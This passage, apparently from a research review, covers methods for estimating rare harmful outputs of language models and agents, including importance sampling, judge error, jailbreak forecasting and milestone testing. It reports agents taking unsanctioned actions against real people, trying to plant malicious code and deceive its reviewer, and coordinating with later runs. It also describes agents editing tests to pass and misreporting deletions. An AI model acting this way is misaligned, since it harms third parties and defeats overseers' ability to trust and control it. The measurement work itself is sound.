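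Some of this increase may come from changes in meaning. One request for how to beat up a neighbor without getting caught was reworded as a request for how to "physically confront" him and avoid detection. Another rewording leaves out the user's admission that a credit card dispute is a trick. A model might reasonably be more willing to answer these milder requests.

An estimate for one wording can therefore be far too low for the request as a whole. Suppose people asked Llama-3.1-8B the gender question equally often in its original wording and in each of its 25 rewordings. Even if 24 of the rewordings were as safe as the original, the riskiest one would raise the average probability to about 5 × 10⁻⁵, nearly 400 times the estimate for the original wording.

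The researchers also used these estimates to predict the risk from new queries. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a probability of at most τ, then the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. They estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings, and the predictions closely matched results from the other 70%. But the split was random, so nearly every request had rewordings in both groups. The result shows that the method can predict the risk from new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting it for new requests. Unlike the Gumbel-tail method, this method also can't predict a probability higher than the highest in its sample.

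### How much of the rate could be judge error

All of these results depend on the StrongREJECT judge, a small model that Souly and colleagues trained from Google's Gemma-2B. The judge is instructed to rate answers from 1 to 5, and it can give middle ratings to answers that are vague, incomplete or incorrect. The cut-off of 0.75 presumably corresponds to a rating of 4, so a response can count as harmful even if it only partly helps. One reply that scored 0.75 warns that making a fake passport is illegal and then offers the "general steps".

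Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, but they report no human check of this one. As a rough test, we can ask how often the judge would have to flag harmless replies to produce the published figures by itself. The last column assumes that the model never gives a harmful reply and that the judge flags every reply with the same small probability:

| Model | Requests with a harmful temperature-0 reply | Requests with at least one in 10,000 samples | False-positive rate that would explain the samples |
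|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

A false-positive rate of only one in 10,000 could therefore account for the whole figure for Qwen2.5-7B. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests a lower rate, because with a uniform false-positive rate much above 2 × 10⁻⁵, the judge would have flagged replies to more than 17.9% of its requests. If the same limit applied to Llama-3.1-8B, judge errors could explain only a small part of its 74.0%, and at least 68% of the requests would have drawn a reply that the judge flagged for another reason.

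However, the judge's error rate may well differ between models. If Olmo-3-7B refuses in one short sentence and Llama-3.1-8B adds a paragraph about the subject, the judge has more chances to mistake a Llama refusal for an answer. The errors could also concentrate on certain requests. A judge that flags one in 1,000 refusals on a sixth of the topics and none on the rest would flag about 17% of requests, even though its average error rate is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴.

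The experiment with rewordings is better evidence that the models sometimes comply. At a false-positive rate of 10⁻⁴, about 1% of requests would be falsely flagged at least once in 100 replies, far below the 31% to 64% that the researchers found. Random errors on refusals can't explain that difference. However, the judge could still be counting vague or useless answers as compliance, as the low precision of a StrongREJECT judge in *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests.

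A small human check can be useful. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, used a different judge on AIRBench, a benchmark of prompts covering many kinds of risk. One author scored 200 responses without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on 80% of them. The judge had a precision of 81.1% and a sensitivity of 76.0%, and it wrongly flagged 17 of the 104 harmless responses. Those harmless responses must have been unusually hard to judge, since the judge flagged only 0.63% of all responses from one of the two models. The check therefore provides little evidence about the judge's false-positive rate on ordinary refusals, but it does show that about a fifth of the flags in the sample were wrong.

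### Why importance sampling tends to miss judge errors

On average, importance sampling recovers the probability that the judge flags a reply, rightly or wrongly. In practice, if the proposal rarely refuses, the sample contains few refusals for the judge to misclassify.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in a million times and refuses otherwise, and the judge wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000. The flagged rate is about 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, nearly all of it from wrongly flagged refusals. In a sample of 10,000 replies from this model, the judge would flag about one on average. Now suppose the steered model refuses only 10% of the time. A sample of 1,000 replies contains about 100 refusals, and the judge has a 99% chance of flagging none of them. In that case, the estimate reflects only the harmful replies and comes out near 10⁻⁶.

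In the remaining 1% of cases, the judge flags a refusal. The original model refuses about ten times as often as the steered one, so that refusal has a weight of about 10 and raises the estimate to about 0.01. The average over many repetitions is right, but a single estimate of the flagged rate is nearly always 100 times too low and very occasionally 100 times too high.

For someone who cares about actual harm, the usual result is better than the correct flagged rate, but only because of which replies the proposal happens to favor. The method doesn't remove the judge's errors on replies that the steered model writes often. For example, if the judge flags an enthusiastic promise to help followed by useless advice, that reply enters the estimate with its full weight.

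This gives a way to check whether the judge wrongly flagged refusals. If such errors caused most of the flags in the brute-force samples, the importance-sampling estimates should usually be much lower than the brute-force ones. Angell and colleagues found that the two agreed closely for most requests, which suggests that the judge mostly flagged replies that at least looked like compliance. The check is weakest for probabilities near 10⁻⁴, where a few errors would matter most and brute force is least precise.

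A person would learn more by reading the flagged replies. They could start with the most heavily weighted ones, since a few of these often account for most of an importance-sampling estimate.

### What an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² can mean

The lowest nonzero estimate in the table of rewordings is 5.0 × 10⁻¹², or one harmful reply in 200 billion. Researchers could not feasibly sample enough replies to confirm it. Even if 10,000 ordinary replies to this request contained no flags, the rule of three would only put the flagged rate below about 3 × 10⁻⁴.

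If the estimate came from 500 replies, as those for the rewordings did, the weights of all the flagged replies added up to 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. The original model would almost never write the particular answers from the steered model that the judge flagged, but it might give other harmful answers that didn't turn up in the sample. Suppose the original model gives one kind of harmful answer with a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the steered model gives it with a probability of 10⁻⁴. A sample of 500 would miss it 95% of the time, and the estimate would then be 200,000 times too low.

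The estimate does support a lower limit. Because the weights are never negative and the estimate is right on average, the chance that it is at least 20 times too high is no more than one in 20. So, with 95% confidence, the flagged rate is at least 2.5 × 10⁻¹³. The same argument gives no upper limit, because an estimate can easily be too low when the proposal misses some flagged replies. Qwen2.5-7B's estimate of exactly zero for the same request only means that the sample contained no flagged replies.

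The estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² is almost certainly too low for the flagged rate. It could be right only if the judge flagged fewer than five refusals in a trillion, and showing that would take about 600 billion refusals without a false flag. The estimate is more useful for comparing the two wordings. It suggests that an openly harmful answer is far less likely with the original wording than with the rewording, though the exact difference is unknown.

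### Tilting texts toward a high score

Dorman and colleagues sample rare texts without building an altered model. If φ(x) is a measurable property of a text, they sample from

p_λ(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(−λφ(x)),

where a negative λ favors texts with a high φ. They do this with a random walk. Each step cuts the current text at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result according to its score. They then combine samples taken at several values of λ, using a method from computational chemistry, to recover the original probabilities. This version needs only the ability to sample endings from the model, so it could work through an ordinary commercial interface.

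They tested it on their small story-writing model, TinyStories-8M, with the readability formula as φ:

4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43.

With about 400 million tokens for each method, tilted sampling estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than naive sampling could. The researchers found that a longer run could still substantially change the estimates for the rarest texts, though they were probably of the right order of magnitude.

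Many of the texts with the highest reading levels were nonsense. One names a character "Trurururu" and then repeats "ru" more than 50 times. The formula treats a long string of letters as a difficult word. In an 80-word story with four letters per word and eight words per sentence, adding one 120-letter word raises the reading level from 1.4 to about 8.2. The estimated probabilities of a high score may be accurate, but they don't measure how often the model writes difficult prose.

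The method works best when φ changes gradually, so that the walk can move toward the event in small steps. A verdict that is zero for almost every reply cannot guide those steps. Dorman and colleagues suggest replacing such a verdict with a smoothly varying score that correlates with it, perhaps from a reward model (a model that rates text during training). If the walk uses the score only to find candidates, the researcher can still define the event by the original verdict.

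### Extrapolating from a less safe model

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri use an altered model without calculating any weights. They blend the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a copy without the refusal direction:

blended logits = α × original + (1 − α) × altered.

At α = 1, the blended model is the original model. They measure how often the blended model complies at lower values of α, where compliance is common, and extrapolate to α = 1. On the requests they tried, the logarithm of the compliance rate was roughly a straight line in α wherever the rate was below 50%. For example, if the blended model complies 40% of the time at α = 0.4, 4% at 0.6 and 0.4% at 0.8, extrapolating the line gives 0.04% for the original model.

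They took HarmBench requests that drew no compliant reply in 100 attempts and tried to predict which would draw at least one in 100,000 attempts. Their method distinguished the two groups as well as naive sampling with up to 30 times as many replies. It also beat importance sampling, but their version of importance sampling used the altered model directly, without the mixing, switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues rely on.

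The test measured only how well the method ranked requests. The score would be the same if every estimate were 100 times too high, so it doesn't show that the estimated probabilities are accurate. Judge errors could also put requests in the wrong group. Even a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 would misplace most of the requests that the model always refuses. The fitted line would probably not reflect these errors, because it relies on blends that comply much more often than the judge makes mistakes.

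Any pass-or-fail check can define the event, including whether a longer conversation ever produces a harmful reply. However, the event must be common in the altered model, and removing the refusal direction may not make every harm more common. For example, it might not change how often an answer meant to help contains an error, such as a wrong dose.

### Forecasting repeated attempts

An attacker who can try again cares about the chance of at least one success in N attempts. Feng and colleagues forecast the share of requests that will succeed at least once. Their method, SABER, assumes that the success probabilities of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If Sₙ is the share of requests that succeeded within n attempts, the forecast for a larger N is

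S_N ≈ 1 − (1 − Sₙ) · (n/N)^α,

where α is a parameter of the fitted curve. If 80% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast is about 90% for 1,000 attempts and 95% for 10,000.

SABER was tested on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two target models and two judges. It used 100 attempts per request to forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Treating each request's observed success rate as exact gave an error of 12.04 points, mainly because this implies that a request with no successes so far will never succeed.

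The forecasts were accurate for each judge, even when the judges disagreed. For random changes of spelling and capitalization against Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate was 97.55% according to one judge and 87.99% according to the other. SABER's forecasts were 96.40% and 88.88%, respectively. SABER predicts the success rate that a particular judge will report, so its accuracy is not evidence that the judge is right.

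The formula also approaches 100% as N grows, whatever the data, because a Beta distribution gives every request a nonzero probability of success, even one that the model would never answer. Judge errors would also make the measured rate rise toward 100%.

Counting prompts instead of responses makes a large difference in ordinary testing as well. Broadwater and Broadwater sampled Qwen 2.5 7B's responses to 5,694 prompts. The share of unsafe responses was 7.50% with five responses per prompt and 7.54% with 150, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554. They also trained a classifier to predict which of the apparently safe prompts would fail later. Testing only the 10% that it ranked as riskiest found 25.4% of the later failures, so a team with few samples can concentrate them on the prompts most likely to fail.

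### Requirements and exposure to judge errors

The five methods need different things from the event, and they also differ in how much of the judge's error on refusals ends up in the result:

| Method | What the event must provide | Access to the model | Judge errors on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-tail forecast | A measurable probability for each of the riskiest queries | Samples, or token probabilities for a fixed text | Included when the probabilities come from judged samples |
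| Steered importance sampling | A verdict, and a steered model that produces every important kind of harmful reply | Weights | Usually missed, but very large when one appears |
| Tilted sampling | A score that rises gradually toward the event | Samples | Included, and more common in the samples if refusals can get high scores |
| Blended logits | A verdict, and an altered model in which the event is common | Logits of both models | Mostly left out by the fitted line |
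| Best-of-N forecast | A verdict, independent attempts, and some early successes | Samples | Included, and they add up with every attempt |

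## Multi-turn agent outcomes as the event

An agent can do harm without writing anything harmful. If it deletes a customer database and then reports that the cleanup went well, a judge that reads only the report will find nothing wrong. A run can last hundreds of steps, each a message or a command to other software, and the harm may come from one step or from several that look harmless individually. To count harmful runs, a researcher can check the environment afterward, have a judge read the record of the run, or set a task that the agent can finish only by breaking the rules.

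### Checking the final state

A state check compares the environment before and after the run. A program can look for missing files, new user accounts or unexpected messages in the outbox. As with an exact string match, two teams that apply the same check to the same runs get the same count, and the agent's description of its own work doesn't affect it.

The check doesn't show who caused a change or whether anyone allowed it, and it misses attempts that fail. Suppose 1,000 people ask an agent to free up space on their laptops, and ten of the runs put the family photographs at risk:

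| What happened | Runs | State check | Judge that reads the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted the photographs after the user said to keep them | 3 | Counts | Counts |
| The agent tried to, but the operating system refused permission | 4 | Misses | Counts |
| The agent deleted them after the user wrote "get rid of old stuff" | 2 | Counts | Depends on the rubric |
| A faulty backup program deleted them during the run | 1 | Counts | Doesn't count |

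The state check counts six runs. A judge that makes no mistakes counts seven, or nine if its rubric includes the unclear requests. Only three runs are in both the state check's six and the judge's seven, even though the rates are close, at 0.6% and 0.7%. The state check is closer to what a laptop insurer cares about, while the judge is closer to what the agent's developer cares about, because the four failed attempts might succeed on a laptop with looser permissions.

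Running the same task without the agent would help identify losses that the agent didn't cause. The timing of the check also matters, because an agent might delete a folder and restore it before the run ends, or schedule a deletion for the following night. A check of the disk also can't find a copy of the photographs that the agent sent elsewhere.

### Judging the transcript

A transcript judge reads the agent's messages, its commands and their results. It can count failed attempts and take the user's instructions into account. But it makes the same kinds of mistakes as a judge of single replies, and if it reads each step separately, false flags add up over a long run as they do over a long conversation.

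Judging each step separately can also miss harm that builds up gradually. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) uses the term "conversational risk accumulation" for cases where every turn scores below the threshold but the conversation as a whole becomes unsafe. For example, a chatbot might explain an entire dangerous procedure by answering ten questions, none of them alarming on its own. The paper proposes monitors that track the whole session, including how far the topic has drifted and what information has accumulated.

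A transcript can also be a poor record of what happened. An agent may write that it deleted a file even though the command failed, or start a script whose later actions never appear in the transcript. The judge therefore needs the results of the commands as well as the agent's summary.

The hardest question is often whether the agent had permission. A judge can answer it only if someone has written down what the agent may do. Even then, the answer depends heavily on how strict the rules are, as Weng and colleagues found with agent runs.

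### Tasks that only a violation can solve

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoid these judgments in *ImpossibleBench*, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. An agent that follows the instructions fails the tests, so an agent that passes must have departed from them, for instance by editing the tests or writing code that treats the tested cases specially. A program can count the passes, so the false-positive rate should be close to zero.

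This works only if the task is impossible. If some honest solution satisfies both the instructions and the tests, the program will count it as cheating. An agent might also reasonably assume that the tests are right and the instructions are out of date, unless somebody has told it which to follow. And the program won't count an agent as cheating if it tries to cheat but fails the tests.

The resulting rate applies only to impossible tasks. If an agent cheats on 30% of them, and one in 1,000 ordinary tasks is impossible, then cheating on impossible tasks would affect 0.03% of ordinary tasks. The agent might also cheat on tasks that have an honest solution, but the test doesn't measure how often. A pass also doesn't show that the agent would do anything more damaging than edit a test file.

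Cheating also complicates measurements of what an agent can do. Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 ordinary tasks honestly, passes 20 by cheating, and fails the other 40. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 50% if the researchers discard the runs where it cheated.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

In August 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, published an *Incident Report* on 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person who had to approve it.

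The result is 8.2% if the unit is a run, or 0.16 actions per run. Both figures hide large differences between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Actions | Share of runs | Actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 | 20.9% | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 | 2.9% | 0.06 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 | 8.2% | 0.16 |

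(Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5.)

The overall share depends on how many times AISI ran each model. If each of the seven models had equal weight, the share would be 3.4% instead of 8.2%. A rate per step would be far smaller. If each run had 500 steps, for example, the 19 actions would amount to about three per 10,000 steps.

The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. If the 122 runs had been independent, a standard 95% interval for ten events would be about 4% to 15%. The uncertainty here is greater because one run could lead to violations in another. AISI describes the 19 actions as a few connected behaviors, most of them part of one sustained effort by one agent, so a count of separate incidents would be lower than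 19.

The choice of event matters even more than the unit. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI investigated and found no resulting real-world harm. Counting runs that caused actual harm would give zero out of 122, while counting runs with an attempt gives ten. A person stopped the malicious code, and AISI says that several attempts came close to succeeding, so the absence of harm is weak evidence about what would happen with a less careful reviewer.

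The agents' permissions were also unclear. Nobody had specifically told them not to use the internet in this way or not to deceive people, so a definition that requires the agent to break an explicit prohibition might exclude most or all of the ten runs. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the intended limits. The faulty prompts don't explain all of the behavior, because agents acted similarly in some runs with the correct instructions. AISI is unsure when the agents understood that their targets were real, so nobody can yet apply a definition that requires intent to harm real people.

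AISI found the incident because a security monitor detected unusual data leaving its systems. Staff then combined automated scans of the transcripts with expert review. The published report gives no estimate of how many actions this process might have missed. AISI also cautions that it can't yet say how likely such behavior is in other settings.

### From steps to runs

If each step has a probability p of containing a violation, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in m steps is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, as with aggregate risk over many queries. With p = 10⁻⁴ and 200 steps, this is 1.98%. But violations in an agent run are rarely independent, because an agent that has started down a forbidden route may keep going. Each row of this table has the same average rate of one violation in 10,000 steps:

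| Pattern of violations over 200-step runs | Runs with at least one |
|---|---|
| Never more than one in the same run | 2% |
| Independent | 1.98% |
| One run in 1,000 has a 10% chance at every step, and the rest have none | 0.1% |
| One run in 10,000 has a violation at every step, and the rest have none | 0.01% |

For a rare event with a known average rate per step, the independence formula gives nearly the highest possible rate per run. If violations cluster, the true rate per run can be up to 200 times lower.

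The formula can also give a rate that is much too low if the tested steps differ from those in actual use. Suppose the chance of a violation is 10⁻⁴ in each of the first 100 steps and 10⁻³ in each of the next 100. A researcher who tests only the first 100 steps would predict that 2% of 200-step runs contain a violation, but the true figure is about 10%. Such a rise is plausible, since AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models toward solutions that break the rules, and an agent may take many steps to run out of permitted solutions.

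The maximum length of a run is part of the definition of the event. AISI's *More compute, more capability* points out that standard evaluations limit how much computation an agent can use, and that raising the limit changes the measured capability. AISI measured capability rather than harm, but an agent that stops after 50 steps also has fewer opportunities to do damage.

### Guarantees for conversations

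If each turn has a minimum probability of being safe, whatever safe conversation came before it, multiplying these minimums gives a lower bound on the probability that the whole conversation is safe, even if the turns aren't independent. With a minimum of 0.99 per turn, a 20-turn conversation has at least a 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, chance of being safe. For 100 turns, the lower bound falls to about 37%, even if nearly all real conversations of that length are safe.

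*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to slow this decline. It groups similar turns into modes, then sets separate limits on the risk within a mode and the risk of moving between modes. In experiments on six language models, measured safety was higher than the guaranteed minimum, as a valid guarantee requires, but that minimum could still be far below the true probability of safety.

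A researcher can avoid combining turns by sampling whole conversations, as *Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying language-model systems, does in one of its examples. Each conversation has three harmful questions from a set of seven, and each question after the first must be similar to the one before. The model sees the conversation so far, and a judge marks each response as safe or unsafe. In a second version, the next question depends on whether the model complied with the last one.

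The first version allows only 22 sequences of questions. Sampling can give a sound estimate of how often the judge would flag a conversation from that set, but people could ask similar questions in many other ways. Restricting the set gives an exact input distribution, which makes the certificate meaningful.

### Reweighting a whole conversation

Angell and colleagues suggest extending importance sampling from single replies to conversations. If cₜ is the user's message at turn t and xₜ is the model's reply, the weight of an n-turn conversation is

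w = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | c₁, …, cₜ, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / q(xₜ | c₁, …, cₜ, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), for t = 1 to n,

where p is the original model and q is the proposal. The rest of the calculation is the same as for single replies. They propose this as future work and haven't tested it. Their experiments covered only single-turn queries to models that don't write out their reasoning.

The method needs a user simulator, a model that writes the user's side of the conversation. A researcher can't reuse recorded messages, because a real user would have reacted differently to the proposal's replies. The same simulator answers both models, so the user's probabilities cancel out of the weight. The weights therefore can't correct a bad simulator. Suppose a model gives harmful instructions only to people who rephrase their request five times. If 1% of real users would persist that long but 20% of simulated users do, the estimate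 will be 20 times too high, no matter how many conversations the researcher samples.

For an agent, the researcher also needs a realistic copy of its environment. The proposal model is less safe and has working tools, so running it on a real company's servers would be reckless.

The weights become a problem as conversations get longer. Suppose the logarithm of each turn's ratio is normally distributed with a variance of 0.5, independently of the other turns. Over n turns the variances add up to 0.5n. For weights of this kind, the average of w² is e^(0.5n) times the square of the average of w, and this factor is roughly how many weighted conversations it takes to match one equally weighted conversation:

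| Turns | Variance of the log weight | Weighted conversations per equally weighted one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 12 |
| 10 | 5 | 148 |
| 20 | 10 | about 22,000 |

After 20 turns, a few very large weights account for most of the average, and a sample of ordinary size probably won't include them. The median weight is only 1/148 of the average, so most estimates would be much too low.

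Importance sampling could still be better than naive sampling for a sufficiently rare event. If half of the proposal's conversations are harmful and their weights vary as in the last row, importance sampling needs about 44,000 conversations to match the precision of naive sampling with one expected event. The two methods therefore break even when the event occurs about once in 44,000 conversations, and importance sampling needs fewer samples for rarer events. With either method, a precise estimate would take many times 44,000 conversations.

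Keeping the proposal closer to the original model would help. If the proposal writes only the first few tokens of each reply, the variance might fall to 0.2 per turn, which gives a factor of about 55 over 20 turns. If it intervenes in only one turn, the factor is about 1.2. But the researcher would have to know which turn matters, and a proposal that intervenes so little may not make the event common.

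### Breaking a run into milestones

The milestone method, which Phuong and colleagues proposed in 2024, divides a task into stages and tests each one separately. For four milestones,

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × P(M₃ | M₂) × P(M₄ | M₃).

To estimate the third factor, a researcher starts the agent in a state where the first two milestones are already complete. If each of the four factors is 0.1, the agent finishes the task once in 10,000 runs on average, and a researcher who does 400 full runs has a 96% chance of seeing no successes. Splitting the same 400 runs into 100 per milestone gives an estimate with a relative error of about 64%, which is rough but much more informative than an estimate of zero. The method resembles multilevel splitting, with stages of the task in place of rising thresholds.

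In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested the method on tasks that involved running code and solving logic and math problems, mostly with GPT-4o. They compared 100 full runs of each task with 100 runs per milestone. When a full run counted as successful only if the agent completed every milestone in order, the true success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval for one task. When only the final answer mattered, it fell outside for seven of the ten tasks, and the milestone estimates were consistently too low.

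The estimates were too low because the method counts only one route to the goal. Højmark and colleagues had even chosen highly sequential tasks, which should favor the method. For harmful outcomes, low estimates are dangerous because they make an agent look safer than it is. An agent can destroy a database by deleting it, overwriting it with an old backup or filling the disk until the database fails, and a list of milestones for the first route leaves out the other two.

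They also tested a second method from Phuong and colleagues, in which an expert chooses among several possible next steps. If the expert picks the i-th most likely option, the method multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)), so even picking the most likely option halves it. An agent that would get all ten steps of a task right unaided would therefore receive an estimated success rate of 1/1,024. The method's estimates had little relation to the true success rates and were always too low.

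Both methods measure whether an agent can finish an assigned task. A rate of unauthorized behavior also depends on whether the agent would start that behavior. If a researcher places the agent in a state where the first forbidden step is already complete, the test doesn't measure whether the agent would have taken that step, and the agent may take the completed step as a sign that the rest is allowed.

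*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) describes an older approach that needs no milestones. It trains a predictor of how likely an agent is to fail from each starting state, so testers can focus on the riskiest ones. Because the predictor has to learn from past failures, it may miss a kind of failure that has never occurred.

### What forty failed tests can support

In the study by Phuong and colleagues, two of Google's Gemini models each failed all ten unaided runs at all four milestones of one task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many attempts, each a single try at one milestone, an agent with 40 such failures could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at a confidence level of 97.5%.

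The answer is at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if it keeps its progress. Forty failures are compatible with a success rate of 8.8% per milestone, because 0.912⁴⁰ is about 2.5%. At that rate, the chance of passing all four milestones in a row is about 6 × 10⁻⁵. Such a streak could begin at 166 places in 169 attempts, so the total chance of one is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs four successes, which don't have to be consecutive. It has a 0.8% chance of getting them in ten attempts and a 1.2% chance in eleven.

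An agent that saves its files between sessions is closer to the second case. The same test results can therefore support very different claims about deployment, depending on what the agent loses when an attempt fails.

Both figures also depend on two conditions that the tests don't check. The agent must have no other route to the goal, and its chance of passing a milestone must never be higher in deployment than in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show how a hidden common cause breaks the second condition. Suppose 1% of deployments have a configuration error that lets the agent pass every milestone, and without the error, it never passes any. Each milestone, tested in a fresh deployment, has a success rate of 1%. For a task with two milestones, multiplying these rates gives 0.01%, but the true chance of passing both is 1%.

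### Estimating jailbreaks across many users

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, apply splitting to a population in which most users are harmless and a small fraction η are attackers. The attackers use PAIR, a method in which a second language model keeps revising a request over as many as 20 turns. The event is a verdict from Llama Guard, which has to assign a probability above 0.80 that the response is unsafe. SCARCE estimates its rate as follows:

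1. Record Llama Guard's internal vectors as it reads each response, and compress them.
2. Score each vector by its position along one direction, chosen so that jailbreaks tend to score higher.
3. Use multilevel splitting to estimate the probability of a score above a fixed cut-off, setting each threshold so that about 10% of the samples pass.
4. Multiply by precision/recall to correct for the difference between a high score and a verdict of "unsafe". Precision here is the share of high-scoring responses that Llama Guard marks as unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe verdicts with a high score.

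If two responses in 100,000 score above the cut-off, with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3, the estimated rate is 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.9/0.3, or 6 × 10⁻⁵. Splitting also needs a gradual score like this one, which a yes-or-no verdict does not provide.

For η between 0.001 and 0.1, the estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average. The reference rates were themselves uncertain by about ±28%, so this agreement doesn't show that the method is accurate to within 2.6%. The agreement also depends on refitting the correction in step 4 for each kind of attack, which a developer can't do for an attack that nobody has seen yet. With the correction from PAIR, the estimate for another style of attack was off by about 42%, and refitting reduced the error to 2.93%.

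Wang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about the sampling, the estimate is less than 20 times the true rate with 95% confidence. There is no corresponding limit on how far the estimate can fall below the true rate, and underestimation is the more worrying error in a safety test.

Wang and colleagues also assume that harmless users add a negligible amount to the reference rates, which they calculate by multiplying the attackers' rate of unsafe verdicts by η, the fraction of users who are attackers. If 5% of attack responses are judged unsafe and one user in 1,000 is an attacker, the reference rate is 5 × 10⁻⁵. But if Llama Guard wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, the other users add almost 10⁻⁴. The total flagged rate is then about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, three times the reference rate.

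The data can't rule this out. The corpus includes 1,028 harmless behaviors. Even if none had led to a flag, the rule of three would only show that the false-positive rate is below about 0.3%, which is 58 times the rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. To show that false flags from harmless users add no more than a tenth to the 5 × 10⁻⁵ rate, a researcher would need about 600,000 harmless responses without a flag.

Excluding flagged responses to ordinary users removes the false flags among them, which brings the reference rate closer to the rate of actual harm. But it also removes every harmful response to an ordinary user, such as a wrong dose, and keeps the false flags on responses to attackers.

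Harmless responses can also distort the estimate through the score in step 2. Wang and colleagues calculate that the relative error is

((1 − η)/η) × (share of harmless queries above the cut-off / share of attack queries above it).

With η = 0.001, the first factor is 999, so the estimate doubles if harmless queries pass the cut-off a thousandth as often as attacks do. This is the same false-positive problem as before, except that a cut-off on internal vectors replaces a judge's verdict.

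SCARCE also estimates the rate for a single turn of an attack rather than for a whole conversation. If each of 20 turns had an independent 5% chance of success, 64% of attacks would succeed at least once. With one attacker per 1,000 users, about 6.4 conversations in 10,000 would contain a jailbreak, nearly 13 times the rate per turn. The turns of a real attack are not independent, because the attacker revises each request after seeing the last response, so the rate per conversation has to be estimated from whole conversations.
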